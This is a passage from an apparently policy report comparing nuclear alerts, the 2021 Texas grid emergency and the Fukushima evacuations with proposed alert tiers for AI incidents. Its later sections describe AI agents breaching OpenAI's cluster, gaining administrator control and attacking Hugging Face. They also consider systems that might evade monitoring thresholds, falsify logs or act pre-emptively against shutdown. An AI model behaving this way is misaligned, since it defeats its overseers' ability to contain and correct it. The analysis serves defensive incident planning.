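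Soviet leaders evidently took the danger seriously. They raised their own alert, though not as high, and Burr and Kimball argue that fear of an accident or miscalculation pushed both sides towards a settlement. JFK+50's *Missile Crisis Day 9* (2015), a blog post and therefore a weak source, adds that SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, broadcast an alert message on unscrambled radio channels. If he did, Soviet listeners learned something from how he sent the message that they would not have learned from the DEFCON level alone.

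The third alert was openly meant as a signal. On 24 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told Washington that he might send troops to enforce a ceasefire in Egypt. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, wanted a sudden, dramatic gesture to stop him. He and a small group of officials put US forces worldwide on DEFCON 3 without President Nixon taking part in the decision.

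Launch officers in underground missile bases took their keys and code cards out of the safes and laid them on the consoles. Crews on Guam prepared more B-52s with nuclear bombs on board. The worldwide alert ended on 26 October, and no Soviet troops landed. Burr and Kimball write that the alert disconcerted Soviet leaders, who did not respond. They also think Brezhnev had been bluffing and Kissinger overreacted. If they are right, the alert prevented nothing, although it would have looked like a success from Washington.

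### Losing control of an alert

Sagan (1985), in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management*, argued that alerts can escape the control of the leaders who order them and provoke the opponent into an alert of its own. The loss of control is easy to see in these cases, because leaders choose an alert level without ever having read the thousands of actions in the plans behind it.

Raising an alert level can create dangers that leaders don't have in mind. In 1973, Kissinger's gesture made an accident more likely at an airfield in New Hampshire, where Ed MacNeil piloted an FB-111A bomber with a crew of two. Once he and his navigator had received their secret war orders, each had to keep the other in sight until their aircraft was formally on alert, so neither could sleep. They had slept for less than two hours in the previous 36, according to Smithsonian magazine, and MacNeil thought they might next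 have to move a very heavy aircraft to another base in poor weather.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials raised the alert level to DEFCON 3 because it was the quickest way to secure military bases, although they knew it suited a war better than terrorism. The change also restricted the movements of the President and Vice President and put bomber and missile bases on short notice.

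The evidence for counter-alerts is more mixed, since the Soviet Union raised its readiness in 1962 but did nothing comparable in 1973. An alert is dangerous partly because it changes how people interpret ambiguous evidence. Suppose an officer thinks the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 10,000, and a sensor alarm is 100 times as likely during an attack as otherwise. After an alarm, the officer should put the chance at about 1%. If the opponent has just gone on alert and the officer's starting estimate is 1 in 100, the same alarm raises it to about 50%. A sensor fault that one side would normally dismiss could then persuade it to prepare for war, and the other side would see those preparations.

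In November 1983 a Soviet air army responded to a NATO nuclear exercise, Able Archer, with an alert that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, decided not to escalate. He later asked what might have happened if US forces had begun preparing too, according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021). The Soviet alert was a response to an exercise, which suggests that even rehearsals of an escalation ladder may need to be explained to outsiders.

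### The case for readiness

Alerts also have uses. Preparations take time, so forces that make them early can respond faster or survive a first strike. An opponent who sees these preparations may decide that an attack would fail.

The best example is a limited alert in Korea in August 1976. North Korean soldiers had killed two American officers overseeing the trimming of a tree in the zone between the two Koreas. US forces in Korea went to DEFCON 3, and commanders planned to send a second team to the tree. They timed the operation so that North Korean radar would show waves of US aircraft just as the North learned of the work. The crisis was mostly over within 72 hours. Jerome Martin, an Air Force historian, told Smithsonian magazine that the alert improved readiness and sent a strong signal. But an infantryman who took part remembered coming very close to an exchange of bombs and missiles.

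In 1962 US leaders also had to think about places other than Cuba. *Deterring Opportunistic Aggression During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Costlow, 2025) recounts that the Soviet Union had spent years pressing the Western allies to leave Berlin. A country that prepares for only one danger may tempt an opponent to act elsewhere.

Whether faster preparation is worth the risk depends on what would be lost by waiting. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) wants the United States to take its land-based missiles off high alert and keep them off during a crisis. Leaders who fear losing those missiles in an attack have a reason to launch them on a warning that may be false, while missiles on submarines are safe enough from attack that leaders can wait.

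History can't settle the argument, because all of these crises ended without nuclear war. The Hudson Institute discusses what Sagan has called "the catch 22 of close calls". A false alarm that leads to no disaster may show that the safeguards work, or it may show only that people were lucky.

### Ladders for bargaining

Kissinger's use of DEFCON in 1973 resembled a move on a different kind of escalation ladder. In *On Escalation* (1965), the American strategist Herman Kahn described 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" to all-out "spasm" war. They include shows of force, breaking off diplomatic relations and limited nuclear attacks. Putting forces on very high alert is one of the lower rungs. Each rung is a move intended to make an opponent back down, so it fails if the opponent doesn't notice it or misunderstands it. An alert scale can work without being noticed or understood by outsiders,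 as long as the right people carry out the measures.

The economist Thomas Schelling treated such crises as bargaining. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he explained how each side can raise the risk of a war that neither wants, hoping the other will give way first. On this view, an alert is persuasive partly because it is dangerous. That danger has no benefit for officials who only want to contain a faulty AI system.

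Bargaining of this kind also requires opponents to understand one another's moves. Richard Betts, a political scientist quoted in The New York Review of Books, argued that both superpowers needed to be "thoroughly educated in the dynamics of military alerts". States have no shared understanding of AI alert tiers, which nobody has yet used in a crisis between states.

### Who would read an AI tier?

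Gruetzemacher sees his ladder as less about signalling than about proportionality and authorisation, and this holds for accidental incidents inside one company. Announcements do not affect a feedback loop between trading agents, and cutting off one agent's network access gives a foreign government little reason to worry.

It is much less convincing for his stronger measures. He notes that governments could not contain an AI system spread across several countries without either cooperating or violating other countries' sovereignty. He also mentions that a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, or nuclear weapons, could produce the conditions of his most severe class. A rival could hardly tell preparations to use either from preparations for an attack. Even the early stages of a national network shutdown might look like a country preparing its defenses for a cyberwar it was about to start. The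 AI incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 could help if officials used it to explain a measure before taking it.

A public tier could also make other countries' responders more likely to mistake ordinary faults for loss of control, just as a military alert makes a sensor alarm seem more threatening. Companies would search their logs harder, find more anomalies and report them. If the next tier depended on the number of reports, these extra reports could raise the alert level again even if the danger had not grown.

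Raising the tier might also make the developer's shares fall, which would give the company a reason to argue for a lower tier. Customers who expected the next tier to close a data centre might move their work elsewhere, which could spread the faulty agents to new machines while responders were trying to isolate them.

In adversarial incidents, the AI system may be the most important audience for a change in alert level. Gruetzemacher assumes this in his example of a hidden program that watches the news for relaxed restrictions. He also argues that strong defences and credible containment measures could deter a system considering a takeover. Such deterrence is a form of signalling, which fits poorly with his description of the ladder.

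Deterrence of this kind would work only if the system knew about the measures, believed that people would use them, and expected to do better by holding back. The last condition may fail. Gruetzemacher warns that a system that knows it will soon be replaced might take significant risks. If such a system learned that the next tier meant shutdown, it would, much like a commander with vulnerable missiles, have a reason to act before losing the chance. It might also misread the situation, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they misjudged how the scorer worked.

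### What secrecy would cost

Secrecy would avoid some of these reactions, but a secret alert can still fail to achieve its purpose, as Nixon's did in October 1969. He kept US nuclear forces on higher alert for about two weeks, apparently to frighten Moscow into helping to end the Vietnam War. SAC flew nuclear-armed bombers over northern Alaska for 18 hours at a time. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, interpret the alert as a test of Nixon's "madman theory", the idea that opponents would make concessions to a leader they thought capable of anything. The Soviet Union did not help, and Burr and Kimball suggest that, with no crisis under way, Moscow may have found the alert pointless or not credible.

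Nixon did not tell even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the purpose of the 1969 nuclear alert. State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not explain it definitively, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). Officers who don't know an alert's purpose can't judge which of their actions would defeat that purpose, and nobody can learn much from the alert afterwards.

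An AI alert would also depend on many people outside government. Customers will not know to change stolen passwords, and cloud providers will not know to look for the same agents, unless someone tells them there is an emergency. A secret alert may also become public anyway. Gates asked for no public notice of the 1960 alert, but within three weeks he was answering senators' questions about it.

In 1959, the United States and Canada agreed that when political considerations were overriding, they would jointly decide whether to raise the readiness of NORAD's forces, and whether and how to announce it. AI officials could likewise treat the announcement as a separate decision. They don't need to announce preparations such as calling in staff and testing shutdown controls, but they do need to announce anything that customers or other governments must act on.

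The tiers and the names of the people who may declare them can be public without much risk. The monitoring systems' exact thresholds should probably stay private, because an AI system with access to them could stay just below them. During a live incident, responders would also need to communicate through a channel that the suspect system can't read. After the agents' break-in at OpenAI's research cluster, a company can't assume that its internal messages are safe.

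## How did a tiered grid emergency work in Texas in February 2021?

A grid emergency shows how an escalation ladder works when there is no opponent, such as a rival army, to misread an alert and react to it. In the early hours of 15 February 2021, during a severe winter storm, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, went through all three of its emergency levels in 65 minutes. Its operators probably prevented the grid from collapsing, but more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died.

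The fullest account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by staff of FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids.

### Frequency, reserves and load shedding

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at each moment. North American generators turn in step to produce current at 60 hertz, or 60 cycles a second. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls across the whole grid. The normal range in Texas is 59.95 to 60.05 hertz. If the frequency falls too far, protective devices disconnect generators, which makes the shortage worse and can shut down the entire grid.

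Grid operators keep operating reserves, which are spare capacity that can respond quickly. When reserves run low and no more supply is available, operators have to reduce demand. Load shedding means cutting off customers who have not agreed to it. ERCOT decides how much to cut, and local power companies choose which circuits to disconnect, normally rotating them so that no neighbourhood loses power for long.

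Texas has unusually few connections to other grids and could import at most 1,220 megawatts (MW). One megawatt can power about 200 Texas homes in the hot summer months, according to ERCOT (2021).

NERC defines three Energy Emergency Alert levels, and ERCOT gave each a numerical trigger.

| Level | Trigger in February 2021 | Main attached measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserves below 2,300 MW and unlikely to recover within 30 minutes | Use all available generation and imports; call on some businesses paid to reduce their demand |
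| 2 | Reserves below 1,750 MW and unlikely to recover within 30 minutes, or frequency that operators cannot keep above 59.91 hertz | Switch off large industrial customers that have agreed to it; use other paid reductions in demand |
| 3 | Reserves below 1,430 MW | Load shedding |

The first threshold dates from 1988, when ERCOT set its minimum reserve at 2,300 MW to cover the simultaneous loss of a nuclear unit and the next largest generating unit.

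Many of the measures relied on contracts signed in advance. ERCOT's *Energy Emergency Alert (EEA) Tools* (2021) lists roughly 2,800 MW of extra capacity available in an emergency, including about 1,570 MW from large industrial customers and 1,027 MW from smaller businesses. ERCOT had used rotating outages only three times before February 2021.

### From level 1 to level 3 in 65 minutes

Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW at 8 p.m. on 14 February. Generating units began to fail much faster at about 10 p.m., mostly because equipment froze.

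| Time on 15 February | Event | Frequency (hertz) | Total load shedding ordered (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 a.m. | Level 1 | 59.958 | 0 |
| 1:07 a.m. | Level 2 | 59.868 | 0 |
| 1:20 a.m. | Level 3 and first cut | 59.944 | 1,000 |
| 1:45 a.m. | Second cut | 59.820 | 2,000 |
| 1:50 a.m. | Third cut | 59.496 | 5,000 |
| 1:51 a.m. | Nine-minute countdown begins | Below 59.4 | 5,000 |
| 1:54 a.m. | Lowest point | 59.304 | 5,000 |
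| 1:55 a.m. | Fourth cut; countdown ends | 59.401 | 8,500 |
| 2:02 a.m. | Recovery, after a fifth cut at 2:00 | Above 60.0 | 10,500 |

The lower levels gave operators little extra time. At level 1, ERCOT called on customers who were paid to cut demand by 847 MW. They had up to half an hour to do so, but five generating units supplying 473 MW had failed or cut their output in the previous ten minutes. At level 2, industrial customers reduced demand by 423 MW over about five minutes. The grid's frequency recovered briefly, then fell again as another unit failed.

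Level 2 had two triggers, which let ERCOT declare it while reserves were still just above the threshold, at 1,761 MW, because the frequency had been too low for more than seven minutes. Even this well-measured ladder had two published values for its most important threshold, the level 3 trigger. A public summary from ERCOT (2020) put it at 1,375 MW, while the federal account put it at 1,430 MW. At 1:18 a.m. reserves were at 1,377 MW, low enough to meet the federal figure but 2 MW too high to meet ERCOT's. Reserves fell further within minutes, so the discrepancy could not have caused a long delay.

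The first cut restored the frequency to 60 hertz by 1:26 a.m. Then the grid lost more than 3,200 MW in about 15 minutes, and the second cut was far too small to offset the loss.

Once the frequency fell to 59.4 hertz, devices on many generators began a nine-minute countdown. If it had run out, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, more than a quarter of what was then running. The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for four minutes and 23 seconds. According to FERC and NERC, losing those generators could have blacked out the whole Texas grid, though devices that cut demand automatically might have saved part of it. Even then, losing so much supply during a shortage would very likely have been far worse than the cuts ERCOT ordered.

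### Why the outages stopped rotating

The cuts kept growing after the grid was stable. By 7 p.m. on 15 February they had reached 20,000 MW, about seven times the extra capacity ERCOT had expected from its emergency tools. Local companies had planned to rotate much smaller cuts.

These companies have to reserve circuits carrying at least 25% of demand for automatic cuts, and they avoid cutting off circuits that supply hospitals, police stations and other critical users. If the critical circuits carried another 25%, half the demand would be left for rotation. Cutting total demand by 5% would then mean keeping each remaining circuit off for a tenth of the time. Cutting it by 28%, the top of the range that FERC and NERC give for 15 and 16 February, would mean keeping each one off for more than half the time. In practice, the companies struggled to rotate the outages and had to use some of the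 circuits reserved for automatic cuts, which weakened the grid's last protection against another sudden fall in frequency.

Houses left without power were freezing. People died of hypothermia, of carbon monoxide poisoning while trying to keep warm, and of illnesses that the cold made worse. The figure of 210 deaths is a minimum from July 2021, and deaths from worsened illnesses are easy to miss. FERC and NERC also cite an estimate by analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that the outages cost the Texas economy $80 billion to $130 billion.

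Level 3 was in force both when ERCOT ordered a cut of 1,000 MW and when the cuts reached 20,000 MW. This was useful in the control room because operators could increase the cuts without another declaration. But the level was almost useless to a family deciding whether to leave a cold house, because they needed to know how long their own power would be off.

Lowering the alert level took much longer than raising it. At 11:55 p.m. on 17 February, ERCOT ordered the last of the load to be restored, but it stayed at level 3 for another 33 hours. That caution was reasonable because many power stations were still out of service.

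The ladder could do little about the original cause. After a cold spell in 2011, federal and regional investigators urged generating companies to protect their equipment from the cold, but many did not. In 2021, about 82% of the companies that had told ERCOT they were ready for winter had at least one unit fail or lose output because of freezing. An AI alert system that relied on developers' own declarations of readiness could have the same weakness.

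### Load shedding and the gas supply

Many Texas power stations burn natural gas, and the wells and processing plants that supply it need electricity. When local companies shed load, they cut power to some of these wells and plants, which left power stations with less fuel and worsened the electricity shortage the cuts were meant to relieve.

Most of the gas facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the lists of critical users. A facility had to notify its power company to be listed, and the wording of the state's form may have made gas producers think they were ineligible. ERCOT did not choose which circuits to cut and had not foreseen the problem. At least one gas producer had enrolled some of its sites in a programme that paid them to switch off in an emergency, so measures taken before load shedding could also reduce the gas supply.

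Nobody knows how much generation was lost because load shedding cut power to gas facilities. Loss of power accounted for 23.5% of the fall in gas production over the whole storm, but that includes outages caused by the weather. At processing plants, the share of the decline due to loss of power rose from 15% before load shedding to 21% on 17 February. Freezing was a larger cause of the fall in production, and 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had them before ERCOT shed any load. The power cuts therefore seem to have made the emergency worse without being its main cause.

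A small effect of this kind is manageable, but a large one can make the measure fail. Suppose operators need to close a gap of 1,000 MW, and every 100 MW they cut causes the loss of 10 MW of generation. They will have to cut about 1,111 MW. If every 100 MW cut causes the loss of 50 MW, they will have to cut 2,000 MW, and if it causes the loss of 100 MW, no cut will be enough. In general, if each unit of a measure undoes a fraction *f* of its own benefit, the amount required is the original gap divided by (1 − *f*).

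One operator's measures can also worsen a neighbour's emergency. On 16 February the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), east of Texas, curtailed power flowing to the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), to the north, to protect its own transmission lines. SPP then went to level 3, disconnected customers and reduced its exports to Texas by 150 MW. Each step was defensible for the operator that took it. MISO and SPP used the same three levels as Texas but fared much better, largely because together they could import nearly 13,000 MW. SPP's load shedding lasted a little over four hours in total, compared with nearly three days in Texas.

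### Changes after the storm

In June 2021 Texas passed Senate Bill 3, which ordered officials to map the facilities the electricity supply depends on and write rules for designating gas facilities as critical. Only facilities prepared to operate in a weather emergency could qualify, which gave their owners a reason to prepare. The law also required weather protection for power stations and at least one load-shedding drill every summer and winter. ERCOT had cancelled its winter 2020 drills because of the COVID-19 pandemic, although practice with the usual small cuts might not have helped much with a cut of 20,000 MW.

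FERC and NERC recommended that grid operators protect critical gas facilities from load shedding and stop paying them to use less electricity. They also recommended national standards requiring generating companies to identify and protect the parts most likely to freeze.

ERCOT kept the three levels. ERCOT's *2022 EEA Overview* (2022) still listed the old thresholds for the first two, but ENGIE, an energy supplier, reports that ERCOT later raised the trigger for level 1 to 2,500 MW and for level 3 to 1,500 MW. According to ERCOT's *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026), operators now start additional generators and use some paid reductions in demand before declaring an emergency. Using these measures earlier gives them longer to work but leaves fewer for the emergency levels.

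A milder test came on 6 September 2023, when reserves dropped at sunset. ERCOT declared a level 2 emergency at 7:25 p.m., according to Talk1370's *ERCOT declares Energy Emergency Alert as grid reserves briefly drop*. POWER's *ERCOT Issues First Level 2 Emergency Alert Since Winter Storm Uri* noted that ERCOT had skipped level 1. NERC's rules allow this. The alert lasted about an hour, according to FOX 7 Austin's *ERCOT issues 'Level 2' alert for the first time*. The event showed that operators could skip a level when conditions changed quickly, but it didn't test whether gas facilities would keep their power during another long freeze.

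### What AI operators could copy

The easiest feature to copy is the operators' standing authority to order cuts. ERCOT warned the state's utility commission on the morning of 14 February that it might declare an emergency, and that night its operators raised the level and ordered the cuts themselves. Waiting for approval could easily have used up the nine minutes in Texas. ERCOT's guidelines (2023) also give operators some discretion over levels and actions. An AI developer could give its on-call staff similar authority to stop a group of agents that crosses a stated limit, without waiting for an executive.

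Developers and cloud providers could also copy the contracts. They might charge less for agent tasks that they are allowed to suspend during an alert, so that the first measures would affect customers who had accepted that risk. Corpus Christi did nearly the opposite when it sold large industrial water users an exemption from drought surcharges.

An AI developer could base its thresholds on a worst case, as ERCOT did with its minimum reserve. If the developer's staff can find and stop 50 misbehaving agents in ten minutes, it should raise the alert tier well before 50 agents are misbehaving. It should also have a larger measure ready, such as stopping every agent on a cluster, in case the number reaches 500.

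Before adding such a measure to a ladder, the developer should check what else depends on the systems the measure would stop. Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. If a company uses one model both to do its work and to monitor other agents, withdrawing that model could leave responders unable to see what the remaining agents are doing. Cutting a data centre's network could also lock out the engineers trying to repair it. Companies could keep a list of such dependencies and test it in drills. The experience with gas facilities suggests that companies should look for these dependencies themselves, since the people who run a critical tool may not know they need to apply for protection.

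Every operator on the Texas grid can read the same frequency, which changes within seconds and shows whether a measure has worked. There is no comparable number for how close a set of AI systems is to escaping control. Counts of unauthorised connections or stolen passwords depend on what each company looks for and how well its monitors work, and an AI agent may be able to falsify the records.

Such counts are more like ERCOT's figures for reserves, which relied on companies' reports. ERCOT found after the storm that some companies had been slow to update them. Operators could also check the grid's frequency, which did not depend on anyone's report. Cloud providers may be able to offer a limited check of this kind for shutdowns, because chips running a model use much more power than idle ones. A power reading cannot show whether a model is dangerous. But if someone knew which machines to check,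 it could help catch a mistake like OpenAI's in July 2026, when the company reported a whole model family shut down and then found one version still running.

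## What did the widening evacuation zones at Fukushima achieve?

When ERCOT's first power cut proved too small, its operators ordered a larger one within half an hour. An evacuation is harder to enlarge, because people who have already left home may have to move again. After the March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, officials widened the evacuation zone three times in less than 22 hours. Most healthy residents got out quickly, but many had to move between shelters, and dozens of hospital and care-home patients died during or soon after the move.

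### From 2 to 20 kilometres in a day

An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power at 2:46 p.m. on 11 March. At 3:36 p.m. a tsunami flooded the main buildings, and three reactors soon lost their cooling. At 4:45 p.m. plant staff told officials they could no longer inject cooling water into two of them. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), this meant that staff could no longer prevent damage to the nuclear fuel.

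| Time | Order or advice | What officials knew |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 8:50 p.m. | Fukushima Prefecture: leave within 2 km | Two reactors could not receive cooling water |
| 11 March, 9:23 p.m. | National government: leave within 3 km, stay indoors from 3 to 10 km | The fuel might be damaged, and staff might have to vent gas to relieve pressure |
| 12 March, 5:44 a.m. | Leave within 10 km | Cooling had not returned, and Unit 1 needed venting |
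| 12 March, 6:25 p.m. | Leave within 20 km | Unit 1 had exploded at 3:36 p.m. |
| 15 March, 11:00 a.m. | Stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | Unit 3 had exploded the day before, and radiation at the plant gate was very high |
| 25 March | Consider leaving voluntarily from 20 to 30 km | People indoors were short of supplies, and a new estimate showed high doses in places outside the zone |
| 22 April | Move out of contaminated areas beyond 20 km, including the village of Iitate, within about a month | Measurements since mid-March showed that a year's dose there could exceed the government's new limit |

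About 1,900 people lived within 2 km of the plant, 6,000 within 3 km, 51,000 within 10 km and 78,000 within 20 km. The prefecture ordered evacuation within 2 km because it had used that distance in drills. The national government chose 3 km for its own order, partly because of IAEA guidance, and did not know that the prefecture had already issued one.

When the order to evacuate within 3 km came, only 20% of residents in the plant's host town knew about the accident, according to the Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which Japan's parliament set up. The earthquake had damaged the telephone network, so only three of the ten municipalities in the evacuation areas received the national orders. Others acted on news reports or their own judgement.

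People still left quickly once they heard. In three of the nearest towns, 80 to 90% of residents had gone within a few hours of the evacuation order. Clearing the whole 20 km zone took about three days.

### Why the zones grew in steps

The emergency plans covered only the area within 10 km of the plant. The IAEA found that planners had started with the radiation doses that would justify protective action at 8 and 10 km and worked backwards to the size of release that would cause them. They had not considered the releases expected from a severe reactor accident. When the government extended the evacuation zone to 20 km, the local emergency centre had no maps of the additional area.

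Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, began revising its guidelines in 2006 to match new international standards. The parliamentary commission found that the Nuclear Safety Commission worried about alarming residents who had repeatedly heard that nuclear power was safe. The revision was still unfinished when the accident happened.

The plans also depended on SPEEDI, a computer system that forecasts where radioactive material will go and what doses people will receive. SPEEDI needed an estimate of how much material the reactors would release, but the equipment that sent the plant's data had lost power. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had tried to connect this equipment to a backup battery in November 2010, but the cable was too short and nobody finished the job. The government Investigation Committee's *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima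 Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* adds that the battery would have lasted only about two hours and that the government's data line failed that afternoon anyway.

Operators ran SPEEDI every hour with an arbitrary release rate instead. The results showed which way material would travel but not how dangerous it would be. Officials neither used them to plan evacuations nor published them at the time. The Investigation Committee thought the results could have helped people choose which way to leave. The parliamentary commission concluded that, without release data, SPEEDI was not reliable enough for drawing evacuation zones.

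The two findings are compatible. From 9 p.m. on 11 March until noon the next day, SPEEDI predicted that any release would blow out to sea. Over the next six hours, the forecast direction turned south, then west, then north. Evacuating the 20 km zone took three days, so a zone drawn to fit the wind would have been out of date long before everyone had left. But a family with a car could have used an hourly forecast to choose a road or decide whether to wait.

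Officials also hesitated to move people who might not need to go. On 23 March the Nuclear Safety Commission used SPEEDI and a few radiation measurements to estimate children's thyroid doses, and the estimates were high outside the zone to the northwest and south. At a meeting led by Prime Minister Naoto Kan, officials decided not to widen the zone immediately, because the estimates assumed that children spent 24 hours a day outdoors. Officials tested children in three municipalities instead, and none exceeded the screening level.

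That was a reasonable check on the thyroid estimate, but it did not settle whether people could live in those places for a year. On the evening of 15 March, a monitoring team in Namie had measured 330 microsieverts an hour. At that rate, a person outdoors would have received 20 millisieverts, the yearly limit the government later adopted, in about 61 hours. The rate would have fallen because some of the radioactive material decays quickly, but the reading was still a strong reason to look closely at the area.

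By 20 March the science ministry also had a US aerial survey that agreed with Japanese measurements on the ground. The government took another month to order people to leave Iitate and other contaminated areas. It had no criterion for long-term relocation, had to consult many local and national bodies, and feared that a larger zone would cause confusion and anxiety.

### Repeated moves and journeys into contamination

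Many people evacuated to places that were later evacuated. Tomioka sent its residents to Kawauchi, which had to evacuate four days later. About half of Namie's residents first went to places the government later included in the contaminated area. More than 20% of evacuees from six towns near the plant moved more than six times, according to the IAEA.

On 15 March the city of Minamisoma gave guidance to residents who wanted to leave, and many went to Iitate. People who left Minamisoma and Namie at around 3 p.m. probably travelled in the same direction as the radioactive material. Officials had described the danger as a circle around the plant, so people moving away from its centre had less reason to suspect this.

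Sheltering usually lasts a few days, but the order to stay indoors between 20 and 30 km from the plant remained in force for ten days, and residents didn't know when it would end. The government supplied food, fuel and medicine, but not enough. In Iwaki, shops closed throughout the city because people misunderstood the order, which applied only to an area in the north.

### Deaths among hospital and care-home patients

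The worst harm came from moving very sick people without medical support. About 2,220 patients and elderly people were in hospitals and nursing homes within 20 km of the plant. Only one hospital had written an evacuation manual for a nuclear emergency, and no earlier drill had covered moving all of a hospital's patients.

Futaba Hospital was less than 5 km from the plant. Officials knew it treated mental illness and assumed few of its patients had serious physical problems, but many were bedridden. On 14 March, patients spent more than ten hours travelling about 230 km by road to a high school with no medical facilities. Three died on the way and 11 more by early the next morning. Another four died at the hospital while waiting for rescue.

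Counts of the deaths vary. Official sources cited by the IAEA attributed 51 deaths to evacuations of hospitals and nursing homes within 20 km of the plant, as of April 2011. The parliamentary commission counted 60 patient deaths in March alone. At the *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*, the surgeon Toyoaki Sawano reported that 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after evacuation and 17 more within three months.

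The long-term figures are harder to interpret. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* reports that 48% of patients evacuated from selected hospitals in the second half of March had died by the end of 2011. Many were already seriously ill, so evacuation did not necessarily cause all those deaths. According to *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, the prefecture recorded more than 1,700 deaths indirectly related to the earthquake. Local committees certify such deaths without a uniform standard, and sometimes without a medical evaluation.

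A later evacuation went much better. Over four days from 17 March, specially trained medical teams moved more than 400 patients out of the area 20 to 30 km from the plant, and nobody died. The teams sorted patients by need, used ambulances and military vehicles, and provided care before and during the journey. These patients may have been healthier than those at Futaba, but the contrast suggests that preparation mattered more than speed for people who depended on medical care.

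### Was the long relocation justified?

Waddington, Thomas and colleagues, in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (2017), argue that the government should not have relocated anyone for the long term. Under their method, the J-value, a safety measure fails if it costs more than the life expectancy it adds is worth. They judged relocation unjustified for all 160,000 people they count as relocated after Fukushima, and for 75% of the 335,000 relocated after the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

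The J-value weighs life expectancy against money, so this result does not show that relocation killed more people than it saved. Deaths caused by moving would be a further argument against relocation. The study also covers only long-term or permanent moves, so it leaves open whether people should have left during the first days, when nobody knew how much worse the accident would get.

The researchers judged the evacuations with hindsight, but this is less of a problem for the April order, because officials had already been measuring contamination for weeks. A better objection is that people may reasonably disagree about how much money or disruption a small reduction in risk is worth, especially for their children. The parliamentary commission took nearly the opposite view of the April order, criticising the government for leaving people in contaminated areas for so long. But it also wanted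 residents to have enough information to make their own decisions.

The commission's own dose estimates give some support to Waddington and colleagues. Only 0.7% of about 14,000 residents of three towns and villages with relatively high radiation received 10 millisieverts or more from external exposure in the first four months. Those doses might have been higher if nobody had left, so they can't show how much good the evacuation did.

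From June, Japan took a more flexible approach to smaller contaminated spots, offering households compensation if they chose to leave but not requiring them to go. This made sense once the immediate danger had passed and people had time to weigh the risks themselves.

### Two separate mistakes

In mid-March, the US government advised its citizens to leave the area within 50 miles (about 80 km) of the plant. That area included Iitate, and anyone there who followed the advice would have left weeks before the Japanese order. This is one argument for starting with a much larger zone, but an 80 km circle has 16 times the area of a 20 km circle, although at Fukushima much of it was sea.

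But the United States was advising relatively few people and did not have to empty the area's hospitals. The only designated radiation emergency hospital in the prefecture that still had enough capacity was 60 km from the plant. Compulsory evacuation to 80 km would have closed it when other hospitals most needed its help. More cars on damaged roads might also have delayed the people closest to the reactors.

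Widening an evacuation zone as the danger grows forces people to move repeatedly. Making the first zone too large moves people who would have been safe at home, and some of them may die as a result. In Minamisoma, all eight nursing homes were outside the compulsory zone, but staff evacuated every resident, regardless of health, because of fear of radiation or shortages of supplies, according to *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*.

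Officials can avoid many repeated moves by sending evacuees well beyond the area that the next order might cover, without enlarging the first zone. They can reduce the harm of a large zone by letting patients shelter until medical transport arrives, provided that staff and supplies can reach them. Smaller steps would not have solved the problem at Futaba Hospital, which was so close to the plant that any sensible plan would have had to evacuate it.

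### Triggers based on the condition of the plant

The IAEA recommends basing the first protective measures on the condition of the plant. Its standards call for "emergency action levels", which are observable criteria chosen in advance. When the plant meets one, staff declare a class of emergency and begin the measures assigned to that class, without waiting for a forecast or a radiation reading from outside the plant.

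Japan already had good emergency criteria, including the loss of all means of injecting cooling water, but meeting them only triggered a report from the plant. Officials then had to assess the report, draft a declaration and brief the Prime Minister, who was supposed to base evacuation orders on SPEEDI's dose forecasts. The national evacuation order came more than four and a half hours after the plant's report. Under the IAEA's standards, the loss of cooling would have justified immediate evacuation.

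A trigger of this kind determines only when to act, so planners still need studies of severe accidents to decide how far the first zone should extend. If Japan had attached its old plan to an automatic trigger, people near the plant would have left earlier, but the plan would still have covered only the area within 10 km.

Instruments can also fail. At 10:10 p.m. on 11 March, the plant reported that water still covered the fuel in Unit 1, but the level had already fallen below the top of the fuel. The gauge had not been designed for such an accident. Staff could be much more certain that they had no way to inject water, so the inability to inject water was a better trigger than the estimated water level.

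Early triggers will also cause some unnecessary evacuations. The nearby Fukushima Daini plant lost cooling in three reactors on 11 March, and the next morning the government ordered people within 3 km to leave. Daini's operators later restored cooling and avoided a meltdown. The evacuation order added little disruption because the area soon fell within Daiichi's 20 km zone, but without the Daiichi accident it would have looked like a false alarm.

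### An equivalent trigger for AI

For an AI developer, stolen files at another company are like radiation measured outside the plant, because in both cases the harm has already spread. An earlier trigger would be losing a function the developer needs to keep control. For example, a developer could disconnect all agents on a computing cluster from outside networks whenever staff cannot list every running agent and stop any of them within ten minutes. Staff could test this ability regularly without waiting for an agent to misbehave.

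An agent taking administrator control of an internal service is also a loss of this kind. This apparently happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, and responding to it would not have required predicting which company the agents would target.

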